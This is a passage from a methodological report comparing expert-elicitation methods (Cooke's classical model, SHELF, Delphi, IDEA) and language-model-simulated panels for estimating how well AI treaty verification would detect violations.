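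The Dutch office-rent study is a rare case in which the answers to the targets became known. The 15 targets were rents of an investment firm's own properties. A year later, the analysts added the actual rents to the seeds. The calibration score of the performance-weighted panel, which gave all its weight to a single expert both times, rose from 0.33 to 0.82, while that of the equally weighted panel fell from 0.06 to 0.005. However, the equally weighted medians had been slightly closer to the truth on the original seeds. Rents in one country also tend to move together, so the result amounts to far fewer than 15 independent successes.

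In the office-rent case, the test questions were also about as close to the target questions as an analyst could hope for. Both were about office rents, with the targets a year later, and no landlord was trying to deceive the panel. On a treaty panel, the test questions would be much less like the targets. Performance weighting could still remove experts who are overconfident about everything, but it could also give most of the weight to an engineer who knows exactly how a current probe behaves in a laboratory and has never seen a host government delay an inspection.

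## How does a SHELF workshop arrive at one distribution?

The classical model combines experts' answers with a formula. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the experts talk until they can agree on one distribution. SHELF needs no seed questions, which makes it attractive for AI treaty verification, where there are few good ones. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it at the University of Sheffield, and it has been available since 2008 as a package of forms, guidance and software. It is especially popular in medicine. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitations for clinical trials, found that over half used some version of it.

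### Before anyone gives a number

The organisers start with an evidence dossier, a single document of the most relevant evidence. The experts read a draft and add whatever is missing. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, explains that the dossier counters the availability heuristic, people's tendency to rely on evidence that comes easily to mind. Experts on a treaty panel, for example, would remember the fake servers in the Super Micro indictment more easily than the records of a thousand uneventful inspections.

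According to Gosling's *SHELF* (2018), the workshop takes one to two days. O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts. They declare any interests in the outcome, agree on what the question means, and practise on a low-stakes question, such as the length of the Moscow underground, which one energy study used.

### Four ways of asking

Each expert first privately writes down the lowest and highest values they find plausible. The facilitator then asks them to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside this range. If they wouldn't suspect a mistake, the range is too narrow. Experts give the extremes first because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

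In the *quartile method*, the expert next gives a median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. The expert then splits each half in the same way to give the lower and upper quartiles. For the lower quartile, the facilitator asks, "Suppose the true value is below your median. What value would it then be equally likely to fall above or below?" In the *tertile method*, the expert instead gives two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts.

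The classical model asks for 5th and 95th percentiles instead, which O'Hagan considers unwise. He asked people on one of his training courses how long a taxi ride to Heathrow might take. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure the journey would not exceed, and others a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. The sample was small and the participants weren't experts on taxis, but the result suggests that people asked for a 95% bound name a value that feels safe.

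In the more visual *roulette method*, the facilitator divides the plausible range into about ten equal bins, and the expert distributes chips among them. With 20 chips, each is worth 5%, so an expert who puts six chips on "50 to 60 detections in 100" gives that bin a 30% probability. Experts find this easy, but they tend to spread chips too evenly and to aim for a pleasing shape. O'Hagan saw a related effect when he asked the same class how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. People gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7% when it was one category, and 10.4% when he split it in two. SHELF's guidance therefore recommends quartiles or tertiles.

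In the *probability method*, the facilitator names the values and the experts supply the probabilities. The facilitator might ask, "How likely is it that inspectors would find fewer than 45 of the 100?" SHELF uses this method only in the group stage, because a number from the facilitator could influence the experts' private answers.

### The rational impartial observer

Once everyone has answered, the facilitator fits a curve to each expert's judgments and shows the curves to the group. The experts explain why they differ, citing the dossier where they can. The facilitator encourages quiet members to speak, restrains talkative ones, and ends the discussion when people start to repeat themselves, because an argument shouldn't count twice when two people make it.

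The experts will still disagree at the end, so in SHELF they agree on what a *rational impartial observer*, or RIO, might reasonably believe after seeing their private judgments and hearing the discussion. RIO would not agree entirely with any one expert, but would find some arguments more persuasive than others. An expert who expects inspectors to find 80% of violations can accept that RIO's median would be 61% and still believe 80%.

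The combined distribution represents RIO's beliefs. O'Hagan objects that a weighted average of the experts' distributions represents nobody's beliefs. RIO is fictional, but a government that consults a panel presumably wants to know what a sensible outsider would conclude from the experts' knowledge.

### From three quartiles to a curve

Suppose a panel has to estimate what share of a specified kind of violation inspectors would find within a year. The experts gave tertiles in private, so the facilitator asks the group for quartiles. SHELF advises changing the method between the two stages because experts otherwise tend to bargain over the numbers they have already written down. The group agrees that RIO's quartiles would be 0.46, 0.61 and 0.76.

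Many different curves pass through or near three points. SHELF's software tries several standard families and, within each, looks for the curve that minimises

(*F*(0.46) − 0.25)² + (*F*(0.61) − 0.50)² + (*F*(0.76) − 0.75)²,

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that the true share is below *x*. A normal curve can match these quartiles exactly, but it gives a 4% probability to detection rates above 100%. A beta distribution avoids this because it covers only the range from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The best fit here is very close to Beta(3,2), for which

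*F*(*x*) = 4*x*³ − 3*x*⁴.

This distribution has cumulative probabilities of 25.5%, 49.3% and 75.5% at the panel's three quartiles, close enough to 25%, 50% and 75%. Its mean is 0.60, and its 90% range runs from about 0.25 to 0.90.

The ends of that range come from the choice of curve, and the panel never judged them directly, so the facilitator restates the curve in plain terms: "This gives inspectors a 1 in 20 chance of finding less than a quarter of the violations, and a 3 in 10 chance of finding less than half. Would RIO accept that?"

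If the panel thinks that 1 in 20 is too low, it can revise its quartiles. Values of 0.40, 0.63 and 0.83 fit Beta(1.5,1), which raises the chance of finding less than a quarter to 1 in 8 and lowers the 5th percentile from 0.25 to 0.14. The outer quartiles move by only six or seven points, but the 5th percentile moves by eleven. This sensitivity is a drawback of not asking experts directly about the 5th percentile. A government worried about the worst case will look hardest at the low end, where SHELF relies on the fitted curve and on experts objecting if it looks wrong. Gosling warns that after a few rounds of checking and revising, bored experts may accept anything.

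Sometimes moving the quartiles isn't enough. A former inspector might point out that the panel has been assuming that nobody warns the host government before a visit. SHELF's *extension method* handles this by having the experts judge one quantity conditional on another. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the state has an informant among the inspectors. For that case, they judge the share of violations found to follow Beta(2,8), which has a mean of 0.20. They keep Beta(3,2) for the case without an informant. When the two cases are combined, the mean share found falls only from 0.60 to 0.52, but the chance of finding less than a quarter of violations rises from 5% to 18%.

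### SHELF and the classical model on the same questions

In 2019 Williams and colleagues tried both methods on three consultants who had helped develop or study a new test for motor neurone disease. The target questions included detection probabilities, such as the chance that the new test would flag a patient whom the existing test had missed at first. The consultants also answered ten seed questions, first alone and then as a group in a SHELF meeting. The researchers combined the individual answers with equal weights and with Cooke's weights. They set Cooke's weights for each seed question using the other nine.

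| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weighting | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The classical model produced the most accurate medians, and SHELF did best on the two scores that judge the whole distribution. Williams and colleagues see this as some evidence in SHELF's favour, but it can't be much with only three experts and ten questions. SHELF also had the advantage of coming second, after the experts had already thought about every question once. They said the facilitators' explanations at the meeting helped. On two questions that everyone had overestimated, the group moved closer to the truth after considering the stated time period more carefully. Cooke's weights might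 also have done better if the experts had gone over the questions again before answering.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in performance weighting. One expert received no weight in the classical model, mainly because of four questions with answers in cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages. Without those four, that expert's weight would have been 45%, the largest of the three. In the SHELF meeting, the experts discussed these questions and their views moved closer together. A treaty panel that mixed detection percentages with false alarms per million hours could have the same problem.

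The experts' scores on the seed questions don't show how well they judged the target questions. The only data on the new test came from the experts' own work, so all ten seed questions had to be about existing ways of diagnosing the disease. A treaty panel assessing power meters and chip attestation would be in much the same position.

On three of the targets, equal weighting produced a distribution with two humps, while SHELF produced a narrower one with a single hump. Williams and colleagues find two humps implausible for a medical test, since there is no obvious reason why detection rates of 80% and 100% would be likely but 90% would not. For inspections there could be a very good reason, such as the informant. Before trying to merge two humps, a facilitator should ask what fact the experts disagree about.

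### What can go wrong in the room

SHELF's main advantage for a treaty panel is that experts hear each other's reasons, but discussion can spread errors. A senior official or a forceful speaker may dominate, and a group that wants to agree may become more confident than its evidence justifies. The introduction to the volume edited by Hanea and colleagues warns that a consensus can leave out the concerns of a small minority and so overlook some potential hazards. In treaty verification, that minority might be the one person who knows how a state could evade detection.

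O'Hagan replies that a good facilitator can manage these dangers. He advises against inviting people who would defer to another panel member, and suggests that people with immovable opinions submit their views in writing. The facilitator can also compare the group's distribution with the private judgments. If it is much narrower than the spread of those judgments, and nothing in the discussion explains why, the facilitator should suspect groupthink.

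O'Hagan's own example shows how much this depends on one person. In a 2014 workshop he ran on long-term illness among people over 85, the group gave a 20% probability to the rate rising by more than 4% by 2035. In private, only one of the five experts had put it below 25%. He says he questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but the written record doesn't mention this. He concedes that a reader will "rightly wonder" whether the final judgments are defensible.

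The developers' advice on facilitators is somewhat inconsistent. According to the SHELF website, an untrained facilitator should be able to run a competent elicitation by following the documents carefully. O'Hagan writes that the facilitator must have expertise in elicitation, and that this matters as much as the experts' knowledge of the subject. Gosling thinks a poor facilitator could influence the result more than a mathematical formula would. The stricter advice is safer for a treaty, because one side may look for any excuse to reject the answer.

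O'Hagan also reports that, in his experience, experts have always agreed on RIO's distribution. This may mean that RIO helps people weigh evidence fairly, but it may also mean that they will accept almost any compromise attributed to a hypothetical observer.

A SHELF workshop doesn't normally include any test of whether the answer is accurate. O'Hagan accepts that nobody can say which of the leading methods is best. A proper experiment would have to assign many real experts to different methods at random, on many questions in their own fields, and then wait for the answers. *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* likewise names the lack of evidence on methodological choices as its main limitation. (O'Hagan has a stake in the matter, since he works as a consultant on SHELF, as he discloses with his lecture *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*.)

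He is right about the gap, but a panel should still test itself where it can. Williams and colleagues asked a SHELF group seed questions without difficulty.

### Experts from rival states

An American and a Chinese expert on the same panel might be unable to share what they know best. For example, an intelligence officer may be confident that inspectors would catch a certain kind of cheating because of a source inside the other government, but can't put that in the dossier. RIO hears only what the experts say in the room and so should give an unexplained claim little weight. This protects the panel from bluffing but also discards some of the best evidence.

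Experts may also have reasons to mislead. A government that wants the treaty signed gains from a high detection estimate, and so does one that plans to cheat, because its rivals may then accept fewer inspections. A government that wants to block the treaty, or to get more access to its rival's data centres, gains from a low estimate. SHELF requires experts to declare their interests, but everyone in the room would already know them.

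Equal weighting limits the damage one dishonest expert can do. On a panel of five, someone who lowers their own mean by 50 percentage points lowers the panel's mean by 10. SHELF has no such limit, so a dishonest expert may convince nobody and have no effect, or may argue well and shift the whole group.

The introduction to Hanea and colleagues' volume distinguishes experts who advise a decision-maker from groups responsible for the decision. In SHELF, experts judge together what an impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion, which suits advisers. Officials from rival states would be closer to negotiators, and their "consensus" on a lower quartile could easily be a negotiated compromise.

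Holding a separate workshop in each country, with the same question and the same unclassified dossier, would probably be better. Each panel could add its own government's secrets, and the governments could then exchange distributions. SHELF allows for more than one distribution. When experts can't reconcile their views, Gosling recommends reporting a distribution for each view along with the reasons for the difference. If one country's median were 0.40 and the other's 0.75, negotiators could look for the assumption behind the gap. Either government might still hand over a distribution it doesn't believe, but the estimate it kept for itself would not have been negotiated with its rival.

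## What do Delphi panels add, and can language models sit on them?

A SHELF workshop depends on what experts will say in front of each other, whereas experts on a Delphi panel need never meet. They answer a questionnaire, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, developed the method in the 1950s. Delphi began with a security judgment, since the experiment described in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) concerned an opponent's bombing plan. Intelligence analysts soon adopted the method, as in the CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971).

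### Anonymity, feedback and a second answer

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, names three basic features of Delphi. The organiser doesn't reveal who gave which answer, so junior panellists can contradict senior ones, and anyone can change their mind without losing face. The organiser also controls what goes back to the panel between rounds, usually a statistical summary. Finally, the group's answer is a statistic, such as the median, so nobody has to endorse it. Experts from rival states might find anonymity attractive, but it also hides which answers came from people with relevant experience, such as having inspected a data centre.

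*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires. After each one, the organiser works out the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, and invites anyone outside it to defend their answer or reconsider. People inside the range don't have to defend their answers, so an outlier who is short of time can avoid writing a justification by moving towards the middle.

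Suppose five experts estimate how many of 100 violations inspectors would find, and answer 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90. They see the median, and each moves halfway towards it. The answers become 35, 42.5, 50, 60 and 70. The range has halved and the median is still 50, but nobody has learned anything about inspections. If the true number is 25, it now falls outside the range.

Dalkey found that answers usually converged, mostly between the first round and the second. On questions with answers he could check, the group generally became more accurate as well. But a panel can also converge on a question that nobody can check, so a government can't tell from a narrow final range whether the experts are right or merely agree with each other. RAND later published Sackman's much harsher *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which compared the method with the usual standards for test design, sampling and the use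 of experts, and called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it.

### IDEA's four questions

The IDEA protocol keeps the private first answer and the revised second one, but nobody tries to get the experts to agree. Between the two answers, the experts see each other's numbers and reasons and discuss them. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people think harder, as Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The analyst then combines the second answers mathematically.

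For each quantity, IDEA asks four things. On a treaty panel they might read:

> Of 100 attempts like the one described, what is the lowest number that the power meter could plausibly catch? What is the highest? What is your best guess? How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true number lies between your lowest and your highest?

The last question lets experts choose their own interval and then say how confident they are in it, which is supposed to reduce overconfidence. The analyst then has intervals with different confidence levels, which have to be adjusted before they can be compared. If an expert gives a low of 20, a high of 70, a best guess of 40 and a confidence of 70%, then 20 to 70 is a 70% interval. One simple way to widen it to a 90% interval is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, which gives about 14 to 79.

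*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats an expert's best guess as the mode, the single most likely value. In a lopsided distribution the mode can be far from the mean, so averaging the experts' best guesses can mislead. In the Beta(2,8) distribution used earlier for inspections betrayed by an informant, the mode is 12.5% and the mean is 20%.

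The intelligence tournament left it unclear whether IDEA forecasts improved because participants discussed them or simply because they reconsidered them. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* acknowledges that the protocol is too new for anyone to have checked its accuracy over long periods.

### Finding experts and keeping them

Four recent studies used Delphi or IDEA on questions about AI, though none covered detection probabilities. The experts, like those on a treaty panel, had to judge things with little or no track record, so the studies give a fair idea of what running such a panel involves.

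Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, ran two Delphi panels. In a two-hour pilot, they asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help, given the hardest hacking exercise the model could solve. Without a model, the chance was 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% for the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% for a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench, a set of 40 exercises. The larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), divided a ransomware attack on a small company into ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance of success at each step. Nine experts estimated how AI would change these factors.

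In the workshop behind *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming someone in the United States builds one by the end of 2035. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in a three-round Delphi run from MIT.

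| Panel | Invited | Took part | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware pilot | 20 | 9 | 5, on the harder exercises |
| Ransomware study | 43 | 9 | 9 |
| Workshop on a US government project | 26 | 11 | 11 |
| MIT survey | 826 directly, of whom 163 answered | 272, including volunteers and referrals | 214 |

In the first three studies, between a fifth and a half of those invited took part. At those rates, an organiser who wants ten panellists has to invite between 23 and 48 people. Finding that many is easy for a panel on AI risk in general, but it would be much harder for one that needs people who know chip security or have worked as site inspectors, and who can also discuss the subject with foreigners.

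Eleven of the twenty people invited to the malware pilot accepted. Two of them couldn't attend, two left after the first hour, and the organisers discarded the answers of two more who had misread the question, so the conclusions about the most capable models rest on five people's answers.

Dropout can also make a panel appear to agree more than it does. If experts who disagree with the majority find the exercise pointless and leave, the spread of answers narrows even though nobody has changed their mind. The MIT survey lost 21% of its panel over three rounds. An analyst can check for this effect by comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed. In the later rounds, Saeri and colleagues also pre-filled each expert's previous answers. This saved time but made keeping an answer the easiest option, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the expert reconsidered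 it.

### How many questions can an expert answer?

In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues needed each expert to estimate ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. Each of these 50 estimates required four numbers and a written reason, and the experts had to repeat the full set after the discussion. Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months of part-time work, even though they had already left out steps at which attackers succeed at least 85% of the time anyway.

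A treaty panel could easily ask for more. With three verification layers, the 24 questions counted earlier for one layer would become 72. At four numbers per question, each expert would give 288 numbers per round.

Some of the answers suggest that 50 was already a strain. One expert, asked how far AI would raise a quantity above its starting value, gave a figure that was a third of the starting value. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels of ability for one of the factors. Either may have had a reason, but an analyst should look for answers like these after the first round, while the expert can still explain them. The workshop on a US government project included a check of this kind. Participants gave the overall probability and also the probabilities of five scenarios that should add up to it. The two figures matched to within a percentage point for ten of the eleven participants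 and differed by eight points for the other.

The malware pilot allowed only 15 minutes per exercise, with 7.5 to read and estimate, 5 to talk, and 2.5 to revise. The experts kept asking what the question meant: how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or had managed it only once. A treaty panel would have the same problem if its question left out the time limit or the state's resources, and 15 minutes is too short to find and fix such gaps.

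When a panel has estimated a whole chain of steps, the result depends a good deal on how the analyst combines the answers. Suppose an optimist thinks that each of three layers would miss 20% of the attempts that reach it, and a pessimist thinks 60%. Averaging the two at each layer gives 40%, so 0.4³ = 6.4% of attempts escape all three. Multiplying each expert's own estimates across the layers gives 0.8% and 21.6%, which average 11.2%. Murray and colleagues use the second method, drawing every factor in a simulation run from the same expert. This is clearly right if the two experts really disagree about one underlying thing, such as how competent the cheating state is, and averaging layer by layer would then understate the risk by nearly half.

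### When a panel agrees

The malware pilot gives reason to be cautious about consensus within a group. The organisers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable, and both groups saw the same material. On the fourth of the five exercises, the final answers were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group, and 33% and 33% in the other.

The groups had settled on different arguments. The first thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. The second thought that exercises are tidy and real malware development is messy, so solving them shows little. Had the organisers run only the second group, they would have reported two experts in perfect agreement on 33%. (On the easiest exercise, before anyone had talked, the same five people ranged only from 25% to 35%, though an easy exercise also leaves less to disagree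 about.)

A treaty panel will face the same argument, over whether a current probe that works on one GPU in a laboratory shows much about a meter outside a government's data centre. The panel might answer yes or no after ten minutes' discussion, and every later estimate would follow from that answer. Running two groups that don't communicate costs little extra and shows whether the agreement comes from the evidence or from who happened to be in the room.

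Experts who know they are far from the others might be expected to give wider intervals, but in the ransomware study only some did. The correlation between the width of an expert's intervals and their distance from the group average ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation may mean that the expert is overconfident, or that they know something the others don't, since, as Murray and colleagues point out, the whole group could be far from the truth.

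Their experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%. Detection estimates have the same ceiling, which can make a panel look more united than it is. If one expert says a tool catches 98 of every 100 violations and another says 90, their estimates seem close, but the second expects five times as many violations to get through.

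The policy experts and forecasters in the workshop gave median forecasts that averaged 34%, with wide 90% intervals that averaged 11% to 61%. The forecasters' medians averaged 28% and the policy experts' 40%. Discussion didn't narrow the intervals, whose average width was 48.9 points before and 50.1 after.

Eight of the workshop's eleven participants wrote that they had raised their forecasts after seeing data on 35 earlier American technologies, though most of the changes were small. The organisers concluded that the workshop had changed few minds, because first forecasts predicted final ones so well (an R² of 0.9). But R² doesn't detect a shift that everyone makes together, and it would have been 1 if all eleven had raised their forecasts by 20 points. Government-led projects produced between 23% and 78% of the earlier technologies, depending on the category, so the choice of comparison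 matters. A treaty panel would probably get a different starting point from customs seizures of smuggled chips than from nuclear inspections.

Adding more experts doesn't remove this sort of disagreement. Saeri and colleagues had experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For the highest-ranked risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, the average chance of a catastrophe within five years was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of such experts, though a minister could easily take it for the range in which the truth lies. With four times as many experts it would be about half as wide, even if they were all wrong. The experts disagreed most sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe, particularly for risks without a historical record, and Saeri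 and colleagues say that Delphi exposes such disagreements without resolving them.

### Building a panel out of language models

In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues used nine human experts for one of the nine attack scenarios and a language model for the other eight. Using a model is attractive because a three-round Delphi typically takes three to four months, while a program can put hundreds of questions to a model in an afternoon and repeat them when the evidence changes.

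In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz built and tested the most thorough language-model Delphi panel so far. They told one model to answer as five different experts, including a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each received the same evidence and returned an estimate, a plausible range and a reason. Another copy of the model, acting as mediator, anonymously summarized the numbers and the main arguments. The five then revised their estimates, and the program averaged the results.

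Lorenz and Fritz tested such estimates on questions with known answers. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid one AI system's score and asked the panel to predict it from the other systems' scores and a description of the task. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, the correlation between predicted and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The typical error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for averaging the other systems' scores.

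Those are good results, but they are limited evidence about a treaty panel. The test used a single round, so it doesn't show whether feedback and revision help. On one benchmark, much of the 0.97 correlation came from differences in difficulty between types of task, and the correlation within a type averaged 0.71. The stated ranges, which would matter even more to a treaty panel than the averages, contained the true score only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals.

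The panel also had a table of very similar results. On one benchmark, its largest errors came when the hidden system was better than every system in the table. No existing table covers a state with two years to prepare.

### Models against human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also gave their panels the questions from human studies. On the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more alarmed human group by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The model was well within the range of human opinion, but this is a weaker result than it sounds because that range was so wide.

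In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues ran a simulated panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five experts. They used a single round because a second hardly changed the quality of the estimates. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and always within 15%. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying such estimates widens the gap. If a panel puts both the number of attackers and the attacks per attacker 70% lower, its estimate of total attacks is 91% lower. For the scenario as a whole, the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage from AI than the model did, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten.

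Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. The model did make one kind of mistake that needs no outcome to detect. It sometimes expected *less* help from an AI that could solve a harder exercise, although the instructions said that such an AI could also solve all the easier ones. (Murray and colleagues suggest that their ranking of the exercises may have been partly to blame.)

*Scalable Delphi* put the same ransomware questions to other models. Their estimates were again close to the human medians for most probabilities but not for counts. However, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to estimate a larger effect from capable AI than the humans did, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had estimated a smaller one. Both the models and the prompts differed, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone. A government that received only one of these estimates would not know that a different model and prompt had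 produced a conflicting one.

The models' forecasts also diverged from those of human experts over longer time horizons. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a well-known study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6.

The most useful result for a treaty panel may be an accidental one, that simulated experts can reveal wording a careful reader might take in two ways. On one question about ransom payments, both simulated panels gave answers that looked far too low. The briefing gave the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the amount they pay, $550,000. The written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, although the question concerned only the amount. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded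 it, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level. An analyst could use models to check a questionnaire this way before any human sees it. Such a check might have helped the malware pilot, which lost two of its few experts to a misreading.

### Five names for one expert

A panel is more accurate than its members mainly because their errors partly cancel out, and they cancel only to the extent that they are independent. If each of *n* panellists is equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average is as good as that of

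*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent panellists. With nine human experts and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to 2.6. With five simulated experts and a correlation of 0.9, it is 1.09. A thousand simulated experts would raise it only to 1.11. (The correlations are invented, since nobody can measure errors on questions without answers.)

Personas appear to add very little independence. In the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and the same persona on different models by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the malware questions with five identical "superforecasters", the average answer moved by only two or three points. The second-round consensus is therefore largely agreement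 among answers from the same model. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models instead.

Using several models helps, although they learned from much of the same published text and may share its blind spots. If the literature on power monitoring covers little of what intelligence services can do to a building's wiring, combining models won't fill the gap. Governments don't have to rely on one country's companies, however. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download, predicted the benchmark scores about as well as the American ones. Each government could therefore run a panel on its own computers and include its own secrets in the briefing.

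### Seed answers in the training data

A language model's score on seed questions may be a poor basis for weighting it as an expert, because its training data may include the papers that the seed answers come from.

In the inspection example, experts A and B had weights of 80% and 20%. Suppose the panel adds a model that has memorised the answers to all ten seeds to within a point. It gives 90% intervals two points wide, and half of the true values fall just above its medians and half just below. Its calibration score is 0.55, lower than A's 0.83, but its information score is about 3.2 for answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The product of its two scores is about 1.76, compared with 0.50 for A and 0.12 for B. The model therefore gets 74% of the weight, and it keeps that weight on the inspection question, which no paper answers.

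A human expert may also have read the papers but can say so when asked, whereas a model can't reliably report what was in its training data. Lorenz and Fritz partly dealt with this by using benchmarks that appeared after the models' training data ended, though this was true of only two of the three. They also removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, and the correlation fell from above 0.9 to below zero on the two benchmarks that give one overall score per system. This shows that the models used what they knew about the named systems, as a good expert would, but not whether they knew a system's general ability or remembered its score. The ice-sheet study was old enough for the models to have learned its results, but they still gave lower answers for 2050, so they were evidently not just repeating them.

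Published tests of power meters are risky seed questions for a treaty panel that includes language models, because any model trained after the tests came out may have seen the results. Newer models may have seen more of them. Fresh measurements would be safer. A laboratory could run twenty new trials, keep the results offline until every panellist had answered, and run the models without a search engine. The human experts could take the same test.

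## Who should sit on the panel, and what could test them?

An analyst has to decide who belongs on the panel before writing any seed questions, because the questions have to suit the panelists' expertise. Twenty fresh trials of a power meter, for example, would be a fair test for an electrical engineer but a poor one for a former weapons inspector.

### The knowledge each layer needs

The open problems that Baker and colleagues list require varied skills. Chip attestation needs someone who can judge whether a finished chip matches its design, even if the factory that made it is working for the other side. Power monitoring needs someone who can predict how much electricity a program should draw on a given cluster, and probably someone else who knows where a host could tamper with the meter. An intelligence officer is better placed than an engineer to judge how likely an insider is to talk.

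Inspection requires its own expertise. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it. One of those inspectors would know a lot about how a host government behaves but perhaps nothing about GPUs. People with both kinds of knowledge will stay scarce while AI engineers earn so much more than inspectors. The paper gives salaries of $80,000 to $130,000 a year for international nuclear or chemical weapons inspectors and $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI.

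For elicitations that span several disciplines, Hanea and Nane advise balancing the seed questions across them or, if resources allow, running a separate panel for each. They add that nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring fields. Separate panels would suit a treaty because the analyst already asks about one layer at a time. But three panels of six need 18 people, and if two rival states each run their own set, they need 36. An organiser with that many seats to fill will be tempted to start with the most eminent experts.

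### Do reputation and experience predict good estimates?

Eminence is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops in which 123 life-science experts rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions from their field. Self-ratings closely matched colleagues' ratings, even where most participants were strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction. Ratings also rose with years of experience. But colleagues' ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any of the six workshops, either before or after discussion.

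Reputation may predict accuracy slightly. In nine of the twelve correlations, more highly rated people were more accurate, and the average of all twelve was about 0.2 in that direction. Each person answered only five to ten questions, which measures accuracy roughly and would make any real relationship look weaker. Still, a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in accuracy between people. In most of the workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was also at least as accurate as that of its most highly rated member, so an organiser gains little by recruiting someone for their reputation.

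Cybersecurity is closer to the subject of a treaty panel. Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, analysed four surveys with a total of 271 respondents. Neither experience nor self-declared expertise correlated significantly with calibration, but consensus with the other respondents did, with an average correlation of 0.41. Holm and colleagues consider consensus a reasonable proxy when nobody can measure calibration. A treaty panel should be wary of that proxy, because the expert who disagrees with the rest may be the one who knows how a state could evade detection.

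Citation counts don't help much either. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them can produce combined answers with unacceptably low calibration. All 320 experts in their 33 studies were established in their fields, but only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In about one study in five, no expert scored above 0.05.

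Some characteristics seem to matter a little. Among 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, those with at least one publication were somewhat better calibrated than those with none, while age, title and type of employer made no clear difference. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found that numeracy scores correlated moderately with accuracy, but education, publications and experience did not. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions. The only two with acceptable calibration were surgical residents, who are still in training, and they received 93% of the weight between them.

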